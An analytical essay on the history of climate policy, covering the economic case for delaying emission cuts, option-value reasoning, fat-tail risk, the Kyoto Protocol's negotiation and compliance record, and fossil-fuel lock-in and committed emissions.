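In *Buying Greenhouse Insurance* (1992), Manne and Richels compared climate policy to an insurance premium. They used Global 2100, a model of the world's energy supply, to look for the cheapest combination of emission cuts, new technology and climate research. People buy fire insurance without knowing that there will be a fire, and by the same reasoning a government need not wait for proof before acting on climate change. The comparison also implies that a government can buy too much insurance or the wrong kind. For example, funding better solar cells might protect people more cheaply than closing a coal plant early.

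How much insurance to buy depends on how likely the bad outcome is. In the mid-1990s the Energy Modeling Forum, a Stanford University project that compares economic models, gave seven of them the same problem. *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences* (Yohe, 1996) reported one team's results. In the bad outcome, climate sensitivity was 2.3°C higher than in the standard case and a given amount of warming did 7.8 times as much damage. The organisers gave each of these a 5 percent chance and treated them as independent, so the chance of both was 1 in 400. Governments would learn just after 2020 whether they faced the bad outcome. On average, the best policy before then was close to the best policy for a world in which the bad outcome was impossible, with global emissions still rising and a modest tax of about $5 to $10 per ton of carbon in 2000. If governments then learned that they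 did face the bad outcome, they would have to change policy abruptly, with a carbon price above $100 per ton and in some models above $1,000.

The most influential case for delay accepted a limit on CO2 and disputed only when to cut emissions to meet it. The IPCC had drawn illustrative paths along which the concentration of CO2 would stabilize at between 350 and 750 parts per million (ppm), without considering whether the world economy could follow them. In *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) drew new paths to the same levels, on which emissions grow as they would without any climate policy until 2000 or later, and then fall more steeply than on the IPCC's paths.

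They had four reasons to expect the later route to be cheaper. Power stations and factories wear out, and replacing them at the end of their lives costs less than scrapping them early. Clean technology should improve. Money not spent today earns a return, so at 5 percent a year a government can cover a $100 cut in 24 years by setting aside $31 now. And because oceans and plants have longer to absorb CO2 that people emit early, the world can emit somewhat more in total by 2100. The IPCC calculated the difference in a 1997 technical paper. For a CO2 level of 550 ppm, about twice the pre-industrial concentration, the later route allowed 990 billion tonnes of carbon between 1991 and 2100, compared with 870 billion on the original route. (A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2.) For 450 ppm the figures were 650 and 630 billion, so there was almost nothing to gain. At every level, the totals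 for the two routes converge over several centuries.

The IPCC insisted that postponing emissions cuts was not a "wait and see" strategy, though politicians could easily take it as permission to do nothing. Following the economists' advice meant taking other steps in the meantime. Companies would have to start choosing cleaner equipment, because what they build lasts for decades, and governments would have to fund research steadily so that cheap alternatives existed when they needed them. The models also assumed that everyone immediately took every measure that paid for itself.

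The IPCC also noted weaknesses in the underlying models. Most of them assumed that technology would improve at the same rate whether or not governments limited emissions. If limits push companies to invent cleaner equipment, postponing the limits also postpones the cheap technology that was supposed to justify the wait. The IPCC thought this effect was important but did not know its size. The studies compared only the costs of cutting emissions, even though higher early emissions warm the planet faster. They also did not properly analyse what governments should do while still unsure which level of CO2 to aim for.

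### The cost of a late change of course

Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, took up that last problem. In their model, the yearly cost of cutting emissions has two parts. One depends on how large the cut is and the other on how fast it is growing:

cost ∝ *x*² + *D*²*A*²,

where *x* is the share of emissions cut, *A* is the change in *x* from one year to the next, and *D* is the time, in years, that an energy system takes to change. Because the second part is squared, haste is expensive. A country that makes the same cut in half the time must move twice as fast, which quadruples this part of the cost in each year and doubles it over the whole period.

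Most earlier models had in effect set *D* at about 20 years, a reasonable average for cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 40 to 60 years was more realistic, because buildings and roads last longer than cars, mines, ports and pipelines depend on one another, and new energy sources had historically taken about 50 years to grow from 1 percent to half of their eventual share. They ran the model with *D* at 20 and 50 years. They assumed technical progress lowers costs by 1 percent a year and used discount rates of 3 and 5 percent.

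When governments knew from the start that they could let CO2 rise to 550 ppm, the results supported delay. The best policy cut emissions by only 3 to 7 percent below their expected level by 2020, and doing nothing from 1997 until 2020 raised total costs by at most 10 percent. With a known ceiling of 450 ppm, the best policy cut emissions by 19 to 24 percent by 2020. Doing nothing until then raised total costs by roughly 70 percent if energy systems changed slowly, and by 25 to 32 percent if they changed quickly.

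Ha-Duong and colleagues also considered governments that did not know the ceiling. They gave 450, 550 and 650 ppm equal chances and assumed that governments would learn the right one in 2020. The average was still 550 ppm, but the best cut by 2020 rose to between 9 and 14 percent. If governments had to wait until 2035 to find out, the best cut was 21 percent, nearly as much as if 450 ppm had been certain. A government that prepares for 550 and then learns that it needs 450 has to rush, which costs more than the money it would have wasted by preparing for 450 and learning that 650 was safe. Hourcade (2010) later explained the disagreement with Wigley, Richels and Edmonds by saying that delay is justified if governments know the target is 550 ppm, while early action is justified if 550 is only the average of several possible targets.

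So the two sides disagreed less about economics than about the chance of needing a strict limit. Dumas and colleagues (2004) wrote that early models generally favoured substantial cuts at once for limits of 450 ppm or less, and found a decade or two of delay fairly cheap for limits above 550 ppm. The hard part was justifying a target. Ha-Duong and colleagues suspected that the case for an early start would be stronger still if companies learned to cut emissions more cheaply by doing it. But Schwoon and Tol later modelled slow change and learning by doing together, and found that the learning had little effect on early cuts and might even reduce them.

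In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aimed to keep warming well below 2°C. Studies had by then found that a better-than-even chance of staying below 2°C requires holding all greenhouse gases combined below the equivalent of about 450 ppm of CO2. This is stricter than the lowest of the three ceilings, which applied to CO2 alone, so governments ended up in the case where delay costs most. That does not make the 1996 advice foolish, because the limit reflects a political judgement about acceptable harm as well as science, and no government had made that judgement by then. But a one-in-three chance of a strict limit now looks like a better guess than the Energy Modeling Forum's 1 in 400 for its bad outcome.

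### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows what the case for waiting depends on. Suppose a danger has a 0.5 probability of being real and would do harm worth 40. Governments can prevent it for 10 now or 15 later. If they never act, they lose 0.5 × 40 = 20 on average, so acting now is better than ignoring the danger.

Waiting is better still if governments learn in time whether the danger is real. They then pay 15 only if it is, which costs 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 on average. By waiting, they risk paying 5 more but gain an even chance of paying nothing, which is option value in its simplest form.

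If the research is inconclusive half the time, and governments then act anyway to be safe, waiting costs 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.25, which is more than acting now. Waiting is cheaper only if the chance of learning the truth is greater than two in three.

Suppose instead that governments always learn the truth, but that when the danger is real they fail to agree on a response 30 percent of the time. The expected cost of waiting is 0.5 × (0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 40), which is again 11.25. Acting now has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of a later failure is above 20 percent. In *Short-Term Decisions Under Long-Term Uncertainty*, Tol (1997) used a fuller model and reached the similar result that present governments should cut emissions more if later governments may be less ambitious.

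However, governments can fail even when they act early. If early action also fails 30 percent of the time, after governments have paid for it, acting now costs 10 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 40 = 16, and waiting is cheaper again.

| Assumption | Waiting costs | Acting now costs | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments learn the truth in time and act on it | 7.5 | 10 | Waiting |
| Half the time they learn nothing and act anyway | 11.25 | 10 | Acting now |
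| They learn the truth, but late agreement fails 30% of the time | 11.25 | 10 | Acting now |
| Early action fails 30% of the time too | 11.25 | 16 | Waiting |

The last row shows that if later action has a 30 percent chance of failing, early action is worth its cost only if its own chance of failure is below about 6 percent. However, an early treaty that collapses in negotiation loses much less than an early programme that fails after construction, because no one has yet spent money and governments can still fall back on waiting. With a 30 percent chance of such a collapse, the expected cost of acting early is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 11.25, or about 10.4, which is slightly less than the cost of waiting from the start.

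The example leaves out a great deal. It treats the danger as either real or not, though actual warming is a matter of degree, and it treats action as all or nothing. It assumes that no harm occurs during the wait, that future costs count as much as present ones, and that a loss of 40 is four times as bad as a loss of 10. It also assumes that the chance of learning doesn't depend on what governments do, though an early policy might teach them something, and that early action doesn't change the chance of later agreement, though it might build trust or provoke opposition. Because the numbers are invented, they cannot settle whether governments should have acted in 1992. The example does show that an answer requires the odds of learning in time and the odds that early and late action would each have worked.

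### What governments learned while they waited

The history of climate science offers a check on the odds of learning. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 1990 and again in 2013. Over the same period, scientists went from being unable to detect a human influence on the climate to being almost certain of it.

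| Report | Warming from doubled CO2 | Cause of the warming so far |
|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C, probably near 3°C | No human influence detected yet |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5°C, best estimate 2.5°C | Possibly natural variability |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5 to 4.5°C, best estimate 2.5°C | A "discernible human influence" |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | Likely mostly greenhouse gases, over the last 50 years |
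| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C, best estimate 3°C | Very likely mostly greenhouse gases, since mid-century |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C, no best estimate | Extremely likely mostly human, since mid-century |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C, best estimate 3°C | Unequivocal human influence |

Attribution went faster because different causes of warming leave different patterns. A brighter sun, for instance, would warm the whole atmosphere, while greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. Each year of measurements made the greenhouse pattern easier to distinguish from natural swings. In 1990 the IPCC expected unequivocal detection to take a decade or more, and a first, cautious finding came only five years later.

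Climate sensitivity was harder to pin down because the same measurements fit very different values. The IPCC's 1997 technical paper used an estimate that greenhouse gases were adding 2.6 watts of heating per square metre by 1990 and that sulphate particles from burning fuel were cancelling 1.1 watts of this, leaving 1.5. The sulphate figure was very uncertain. If the particles had cancelled only 0.5 watts, the observed warming would have come from 2.1 watts of net heating. If they had cancelled 1.7, the same warming would have come from only 0.9 watts, so the climate would have to be more than twice as sensitive. A longer temperature record is little help until scientists can better measure the cooling from the particles.

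Feedbacks increase warming and make its size harder to predict. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds and ice change as well. Without feedbacks, doubling CO2 would cause about 1.2°C of warming. With them, the figure is roughly 1.2/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the combined strength of the feedbacks. An *f* of 0.5 gives 2.4°C, 0.6 gives 3°C and 0.7 gives 4°C. Because equal increases in *f* produce larger and larger increases in warming, even modest uncertainty about clouds makes the upper end of the range very uncertain. In 2007, Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker used this relationship to explain why decades of better models had done so little to narrow the range.

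The science did make some progress despite the unchanged range. Charney's panel relied on a few early models and its own judgement, while the IPCC in 2021 combined evidence from physics, the temperature record and ancient climates, and attached a probability to the result. It could also rule out 1.5°C, a mild outcome that an optimist in 1990 could reasonably have hoped for. But the best estimate was still 3°C, as in 1979. New information is valuable to a government only if it might change what it does, and a policy suited to Charney's estimate would have needed little revision 42 years later.

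Whether waiting for better science paid off therefore depended on what governments wanted to know. Within about fifteen years of the 1992 convention, they had a fairly firm answer on whether people were warming the planet. They had to wait until 2021 for a substantially narrower range for how much warming to expect, which George W. Bush had wanted to know in 2001. Pindyck doubted in 1998 that uncertainty about the cost of warming would ever be resolved, and expected people to keep revising their estimates. In Ha-Duong and colleagues' model, governments learned their ceiling in either 2020 or 2035, and the later date called for much larger initial cuts.

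### A small chance of extreme harm

Most 1990s models concentrated on moderate warming. According to the IPCC's technical paper, studies estimated that 2.5°C of warming would reduce the world's yearly output by 1.5 to 2 percent. The IPCC warned that these were central estimates and did not cover the large range of uncertainty. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the outcomes they left out could matter more than the rest.

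Weitzman's argument is about how quickly the probability of harm falls as the harm gets larger. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of losing 100, a 0.5 percent chance of losing 200, a 0.25 percent chance of losing 400, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as the list gets longer. Statisticians call this a fat tail. If the probabilities fell much faster, the extreme cases would soon add almost nothing and an analyst could ignore them. Weitzman argued that the tail for climate is fat because nobody has observed a planet that warmed this quickly, and there is too little data to rule out a very high climate sensitivity. From the studies the IPCC reviewed in 2007, he estimated about a 5 percent chance that it was above 7°C.

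He combined this with the standard economic assumption that a given loss hurts people more the poorer they are. As consumption approaches zero, the harm from losing a little more grows without limit. Under these conditions the expected harm is infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost anything today to reduce it. Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He thought analysts had to cap the worst possible loss somewhere, but that their choice of cap would largely determine the answer. He also thought a cost-benefit study that left out the tail would be misleadingly precise. On this view, uncertainty about climate sensitivity is a reason to act, and the failure to narrow the range strengthens it.

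William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, objected that the result depends on that assumption about very low consumption. People don't give up everything to avoid a tiny chance of disaster. They accept one when they drive to work, for example. The same reasoning would also justify unlimited spending on asteroids, engineered diseases and every other remote catastrophe, and a government cannot spend everything on each of them. Nordhaus added that people can change course if warming starts to look extreme. The Energy Modeling Forum's models had included that option after 2020, which is partly why they recommended so little insurance beforehand. How much protection the option offers depends on how quickly energy systems and governments can respond.

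Later evidence points to a lower chance of extreme warming than Weitzman estimated, but does not rule it out. In 2021 the IPCC put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 5°C at about 5 percent, whereas Weitzman had given the same chance to a sensitivity above 7°C. A policymaker who uses the new figure still has to decide how bad 5°C would be, and experts disagree about that. In a paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Kunreuther and colleagues recommended that governments in this position compare how policies would perform across the range of possible outcomes, instead of looking for the single policy that is best on average.

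## 1995 to 2012: Kyoto and the demand that everyone join

While economists argued about when to cut emissions, governments held the review they had promised in 1992. In Berlin in the spring of 1995, the members of the climate convention concluded that the commitments in Article 4(2) were "not adequate" and agreed to negotiate stronger ones by 1997. Governments thus started work on binding targets months before the IPCC's first cautious finding of a human influence on the climate, but deciding which countries should have targets was harder.

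### The Berlin Mandate

Annex I of the 1992 convention lists the industrialised states, including Western countries, Japan, and Russia, Ukraine and other states that were leaving communism. Every other member counts as a developing country, whether it is as poor as Chad or as industrial as South Korea. At first this division mainly determined which countries should aim to return to 1990 emission levels. In a decision called the Berlin Mandate, governments then used it to determine which countries would have binding targets. Negotiators were to set "quantified limitation and reduction objectives" for Annex I countries by dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, and "not introduce any new commitments" for other countries. *Global Climate Change*, a report for the US Congress (Morrissey 1996), reprints the text of the mandate.

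The mandate's stated reasons were that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, that emissions per head in developing countries were still low, and that developing countries' share of the total would grow "to meet their social and development needs". Governments therefore accepted in advance that emissions outside Annex I would rise. According to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*, developing countries had also argued that ending poverty came first and that they had less money to pay for cuts.

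Neither the mandate nor the convention set a level of income or emissions at which a country would move to the other group. A developing country could volunteer for Annex I's obligations, but the other members could not add it to the list without its consent. Morrissey reports that by 1996 critics were complaining that the rules included no such transition. State Department officials defended the two groups as a way to draw poorer countries into counting and reporting their emissions.

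### Two conditions from the Senate

The United States now supported binding targets. Timothy Wirth, an undersecretary of state, called for one at a conference in Geneva in July 1996. A year later, and five months before the final talks in Kyoto, the Senate set its own terms. It voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), the United States should sign a climate agreement only if it met two conditions:

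- If the agreement set new limits for Annex I countries, it also had to contain "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce greenhouse gas emissions" for developing countries, within the same compliance period.
- It must not seriously harm the US economy.

The resolution was not binding, but Bill Clinton could not ignore it because the Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to approve a treaty. The senators called the exemption for developing countries "environmentally flawed" because emissions there were rising quickly and could overtake those of the United States and other OECD members by 2015. They expressed no doubt about climate science.

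They did not ask for equal treatment either. The words "limit or reduce" allowed a developing country to accept a slower rise in emissions while the United States made cuts. But the Senate wanted developing countries to make commitments in the same period, and the Berlin Mandate ruled out any new ones for them in this round of talks, so US negotiators could not satisfy both.

### The Clinton administration's search for a compromise

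Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2015) show US officials struggling with this conflict throughout 1997. They proposed a halfway category for the more advanced developing countries and a commitment to negotiate binding limits for every country by 2005. In the meantime, developing countries would publish yearly emissions inventories and take "no regrets" measures, an idea from the previous administration.

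Few governments welcomed these ideas. In February a Chinese official told the US embassy in Beijing that the ideas went too far and that developed countries should first keep their existing promises. China, India and Brazil argued that the developed world had caused global warming and should pay to clean it up. They would take on commitments only when their incomes and emissions per head equalled those of developed countries. The European Union thought developing countries would need to do more eventually, but feared that pressing them now would wreck the talks. Japan's environment agency shared that fear, but a foreign ministry official warned that Japanese politicians would "raise a stink" if the country made strict cuts while China industrialised.

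By about May, US officials accepted that they could not get developing countries to promise emission cuts at Kyoto. In a July paper for senior officials, they reported that most governments had rejected both the halfway category and the 2005 deadline as outside the Berlin Mandate. They also complained that the issue "seems to have been created as a red herring" and blamed industry lobbies that opposed any climate treaty. But they could hardly dismiss the objection, because they had told other governments that developing countries would produce most of the world's emissions within fifteen years.

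In September the State Department considered splitting the negotiations in two. Governments would conclude an agreement at Kyoto without limits for developing countries, then start a second negotiation that included everyone. Clinton would not send the first agreement to the Senate until the second negotiation was complete. The department expected criticism from both sides, but thought that breaking off the talks would be worse, because Clinton and his vice-president, Al Gore, had repeatedly called for success. Governments left Kyoto without agreeing to a second negotiation, and Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate.

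### What governments agreed at Kyoto

The protocol of December 1997 gave 38 industrialised countries binding emissions targets that together amounted to a cut of about 5 percent from 1990 levels. The European Union had to cut by 8 percent, the United States by 7 and Japan by 6, while Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels. Countries had to meet their targets on average over 2008 to 2012, so that one cold winter or economic boom would not put them in breach. The targets left out international flights and shipping.

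Each country with a target received one allowance for every tonne it could emit, and at the end of the period had to hand in enough allowances or credits to cover its emissions. A country that was short could buy allowances from another country with a target. It could also pay for emission cuts abroad, as *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) describes. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, for example, a Japanese company could earn credits by destroying industrial gases at a Chinese factory. Because China had no limit, these credits added to the total that industrialised countries could emit. If the factory would have destroyed the gases anyway, no new cut offset the buyer's extra emissions.

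Governments settled most of the enforcement rules at Marrakesh in 2001. A country that exceeded its target would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30 percent penalty. It would also have to submit a plan for doing so, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. Countries that kept poor emissions records could lose the right to trade, as Ukraine did from late 2011 into 2012. The penalty was weak because governments had not yet set targets for the next period. A country that had exceeded its target could hold out for an easier one, refuse to take one or leave the protocol.

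Canada announced its withdrawal in late 2011, when it was on course to miss its Kyoto target by about 728 million tonnes over the five years, and paid no penalty. The Canadian government said that staying could cost taxpayers $14 billion. Morel and Shishlov calculated that Canada could have bought enough credits for $70 to $80 million, but they used the 2014 price, and Canada could not have counted in 2011 on the market collapse that preceded it. They call the protocol's binding nature "rather limited and virtual in practice". Kyoto also had no equivalent of the ozone treaty's ban on trade with countries that stayed out.

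### George W. Bush's reasons for rejecting Kyoto

In March 2001, Bush wrote to four senators, including Hagel, that he opposed Kyoto because of its exemptions and the harm it would do to the economy. These objections match the two Byrd-Hagel conditions, in the same order, and he cited the 95 to 0 vote in the next sentence. He did not mention science in that paragraph of the letter.

Bush raises scientific doubt three paragraphs later, while still arguing against CO2 limits for US power plants. California was short of electricity, and he wrote that the government had to be careful not to harm consumers. He called this "especially true" given the gaps in the science and the lack of commercial technology for capturing CO2. So even here he used uncertainty to strengthen an argument about cost, and some of the uncertainty was about technology.

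His case about participation was weaker than his figures suggested. The "80 percent of the world" that Kyoto exempted was evidently a share of population. In a speech that June, *Remarks on Global Climate Change*, Bush (2001) said that the rest of the world emitted 80 percent of greenhouse gases, but this figure included Europe, Japan and Russia, which all had Kyoto targets. He also claimed in the letter that the Senate vote showed a "clear consensus" that the protocol was unfair and ineffective, but the senators had voted before the protocol existed, on what any future agreement should contain.

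On 29 March, at a press conference with the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, Bush again objected to the exemptions and the economic harm, according to edie's *Bush pulls out of Kyoto Protocol*. The scientific evidence was getting stronger. The NZ Herald noted that the IPCC had just raised its estimate of how much the planet might warm this century. *Look who's talking*, from India's Centre for Science and Environment, pointed out that the Bush administration itself had just joined other governments in a communiqué acknowledging mounting evidence that people were responsible for warming.

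In June Bush described the gaps in the science in almost the same words Clinton's officials had used eight years earlier, but he gave them more weight. The U.S. Department of State's *Climate Change Policy Decision Paper* had listed the open questions as "how much", "how fast" and with what regional effects, and Clinton's officials had concluded that the United States should make a firm commitment to limit its emissions. Bush instead proposed more research, new technology and voluntary partnerships. He also pointed out that nobody knew what level of greenhouse gases was dangerous. The 1992 convention had left that level open, so a president could now cite the gap as a reason to study the problem further.

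The United States publicly attributed its exit from Kyoto to cost and the absence of large developing countries, and used scientific doubt mainly to help justify having no emission limits at home. These are the reasons the president gave in a letter and a speech, and they may not be the ones that persuaded him.

The protocol could not take effect until industrialised countries accounting for 55 percent of the group's 1990 CO2 emissions had ratified it. Without the United States, the others needed Russia to reach that threshold. Morel and Shishlov write that Russia ratified in 2004, arguably in exchange for European support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization. Kyoto took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it. The Europeans now had a binding treaty without the United States, after accepting a vague one in 1992 to keep the Americans in.

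### Who met the targets and why

All 36 countries that stayed in the protocol complied with it, although Bush had predicted that many countries would be unable to meet their targets. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) used the final data to check each country. Only nine emitted more than their targets: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was about 1 percent of the yearly emissions that Kyoto allowed, and they covered it with allowances and credits from elsewhere. Together, the 36 countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year.

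Most of this success came from the collapse of industry in Russia, Ukraine and Eastern Europe after 1990. Because the targets used 1990 as the starting point, these countries received allowances for factories that had closed before anyone went to Kyoto. Critics called the surplus "hot air". Shishlov and colleagues estimate it at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Rules that gave countries credit for forests and land use contributed another 0.4 billion, and the participation of the United States and Canada would have reduced the surplus by about 1 billion. None of these would have put the group over its target alone. Subtracting them one after another gives a different picture:

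| | Yearly result against the combined target (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Actual result | 2.4 below |
| Without hot air | 0.2 below |
| Also without the forest and land-use rules | 0.2 above |
| Also with the United States and Canada | 1.2 above |

Credits from the Clean Development Mechanism, at about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, would have covered only a quarter of that last gap. More than half of those credits came from projects that destroyed industrial gases, and over 90 percent came from China, India, South Korea, Brazil and Mexico. The mechanism did at least bring large developing countries into the protocol as sellers of credits, though without limits on their own emissions.

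Negotiators had known about the hot air in 1997, and expected the United States to buy much of it. When the United States withdrew, sellers lost their largest potential customer. Carbon Market Watch (2012) put the surplus for the whole period at about 13 billion allowances, and Russia and Ukraine held almost two thirds of it. The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 then lowered emissions in industrialised countries by a further 1.5 billion tonnes a year, which made it even easier to comply.

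The participating countries outside the former communist bloc did improve somewhat. They burned less oil and more gas, and their economies grew through services instead of heavy industry. But they also imported more manufactured goods. Morel and Shishlov calculate that these countries' emissions rose by 5.9 percent between 1990 and 2011 if the CO2 from making imports is counted against the country that uses them.

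### Kyoto's own effect on emissions

Knowing that a country met its Kyoto target doesn't tell us what it would have emitted without the protocol, so economists have tried to estimate that. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, used a method called synthetic control. They compared each major emitter that had a target with a weighted mix of places without binding targets, including US states, whose emissions had followed a similar path before Kyoto. They found very little evidence that the emitters' emissions later fell below those of the mix, as they should have if the protocol worked.

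Other studies have found that Kyoto did reduce emissions. Kim, Tanaka and Matsuoka (2020), in *Environmental and economic effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol*, matched Annex I countries with similar countries outside the group, compared their changes in emissions, and found a reduction in CO2 due to the protocol. de Silva and Tenreyro (2021), in *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes*, reported significant reductions in countries that signed Kyoto or the later Copenhagen Accord, compared with those that did not. The economist Nada Maamoun used a variant of synthetic control and estimated a reduction of about 7 percent. But Maamoun told Climate Foresight, in *Success or failure?*, that "we don't have the business as usual scenario in real life", so emissions without the protocol can only be estimated.

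Estimates of Kyoto's effect depend heavily on the comparison group. Almost every rich country had a Kyoto target, so many of the countries left for comparison were poorer and growing faster. A researcher who doesn't fully correct for this may credit the treaty with a difference that would have appeared anyway. The protocol may also have pushed some production into countries without targets, which would raise their emissions and make Kyoto look more effective than it was. Almer and Winkler avoid some of these problems by studying countries one at a time, but a modest effect is hard to detect in a single country.

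Even the favourable estimates imply a small effect on the climate. The 36 countries produced 24 percent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2010, so cutting their emissions by 7 percent would have lowered the world total by less than 2 percent. Global emissions rose by 44 percent between 1997 and 2012, according to Harvard University's *Kyoto protocol and Paris agreement*, mostly because of growth in developing countries.

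### The division of 1992

China's CO2 emissions rose from 3.57 billion tonnes in 1997 to 5.88 billion in 2005 and overtook those of the United States a year later, according to The National's *A quarter of a century on, what did the Kyoto Protocol achieve?* (2022). China never had a target under Kyoto. This complicates the argument that governments should act early, because the rule that exempted China came from the early treaty of 1992. The treaty's division between Annex I countries and everyone else had little effect at first, since nobody had a binding limit. In 1997 it determined which countries would have one, and by 2001 it was the first reason the US president gave for rejecting the protocol.

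The division shows that rules can cause lock-in, as power stations do. Countries outside Annex I had a good reason to stay outside it, and changing the list required their consent. Clinton's officials had seen in 1993 that reopening the convention was risky, because developing countries might try to rewrite other parts of it. Governments had sorted countries by the economic conditions of about 1990, and their successors had to negotiate within those groups after conditions had changed. The climate record therefore contains some evidence that an early agreement can do harm.

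Developing countries had strong arguments against this demand. In 1997, China emitted about 3 tonnes of CO2 per person and the United States about 20. Warming depends on cumulative CO2 emissions, most of which had come from industrialised countries. Richer countries also had not shown that they would keep their promises. The US Department of State admitted in 1993 that most of those with firm national targets had made little progress in choosing measures to meet them. China and India would almost certainly have refused a treaty with the same limits for everyone, so waiting for one would have meant no treaty. Even if they had accepted limits, the US Senate's economic condition would have remained.

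A better-designed early treaty might have avoided part of the problem. Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country qualified for the ten extra years only while its use of the chemicals per person stayed low. The climate convention could similarly have moved a country into Annex I once its income or emissions per person passed a threshold. It is uncertain whether developing countries would have agreed. They would have risked less by agreeing in 1992, when Annex I carried no binding limits, but India was already insisting that richer countries pay for any climate action it took.

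## What was built during the delay

People have emitted more CO2 from fossil fuels and cement since governments adopted the 1992 convention than in all the years before it. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) gives the yearly amounts in tonnes of carbon. Converted to CO2, they are:

| Year | CO2 from fossil fuels and cement (billion tonnes) | Part from coal |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
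| 1992 | 22.5 | 8.4 |
| 2000 | 25.5 | 9.2 |
| 2010 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| 2024 | 38.6 | 15.8 |

CO2 emissions from 1993 to 2024 total about 1,000 billion tonnes, or 54 percent of all emissions since 1850. By the IPCC's best estimate, that much CO2 causes about 0.45°C of warming. The recent share is smaller when other gases and deforestation are included. *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026) included both and found that 40 to 45 percent of emissions since 1850 came after 1990.

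Most of the growth came after 2000. Yearly emissions rose by 3 billion tonnes in the eight years after the convention and by almost 8 billion in the following decade, and coal accounted for about 60 percent of that second increase.

Emissions may now be close to their peak. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, the yearly estimate of an international group of scientists, projects 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 for 2026, 0.4 percent less than in 2025. Including deforestation and other land-use changes, the total is 43.3 billion tonnes. But the fall is partly due to the Iran conflict, which disrupted oil supplies. It is also smaller than the uncertainty in the projection, which ranges from a 1.5 percent fall to a 0.6 percent rise according to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026).

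### How fossil fuels became hard to replace

Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argued that governments had done so little, even after the IPCC detected a human influence on the climate in 1995, because industrial economies had become locked into fossil fuels. In Unruh's account, technologies, companies and public institutions had grown up together, and each made the others harder to change.

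The process starts with what economists call increasing returns: a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Factories spread their fixed costs over more units, engineers learn from experience, and buyers become confident that the product will last. Networks also grow around it, as filling stations did around the petrol car. Early luck can therefore decide which technology wins. In 1885, according to Unruh, petrol engines looked less promising than steam or electricity for powering a carriage. But petrol was a cheap by-product of making kerosene, and a petrol car's victory in an 1895 race persuaded the carmaker Ransom Olds to switch to it. Mass production then lowered the price and improved the engine until its rivals could not catch up.

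Companies and governments add to this advantage. Firms train staff and build supply chains for the technology they already sell, while public agencies build roads and often subsidise fuel. Unruh called this arrangement, which includes businesses that burn no fuel themselves, a techno-institutional complex. Seto, Davis and colleagues point out in *Carbon Lock-In* (2016) that a pipeline or refinery has little other use, so its owners have a strong reason to oppose policies that reduce demand for oil and gas.

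A finished power plant also has a price advantage over any replacement. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $60 per megawatt-hour, half to repay construction costs and half for fuel and maintenance. Before the plant is built, a wind farm that can sell power at $50 is the better investment. Afterwards, the wind farm has to sell below $30 to make closing the plant worthwhile, because closing it wouldn't recover the money spent on construction. Ten years of delay in which such plants are built can therefore be expensive, even if the delay doesn't change anyone's mind about climate policy.

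Unruh thought lock-in was persistent but not permanent, and argued in a later paper that industrial countries might need a push from outside to escape it. His theory explains well why clean technology spreads slowly. It is less convincing as the main explanation for weak climate policy, because Unruh gave a historical account without testing it against other explanations, such as free-riding, which would also lead governments to do little.

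### Counting emissions that have not happened yet

Researchers measure part of this lock-in as committed emissions. They list the world's power plants, factories and vehicles, estimate how much CO2 each emits in a year, and multiply by the years it is expected to keep running. A coal plant that emits 4 million tonnes a year and has 25 years left has committed emissions of 100 million tonnes.

In 2010, Steven Davis and two colleagues made the first global estimate of how much carbon dioxide existing energy infrastructure would emit over its remaining life. According to Seto and colleagues, the total was 496 billion tonnes, nearly half of it from power plants. In 2019, Dan Tong, Davis and others repeated the estimate with newer data and got 658 billion tonnes, plus another 188 billion if companies built all the power plants they were then planning. The IPCC adopted similar figures in its 2022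 report. So these committed emissions grew by about a third in less than ten years, although governments held climate talks every year.

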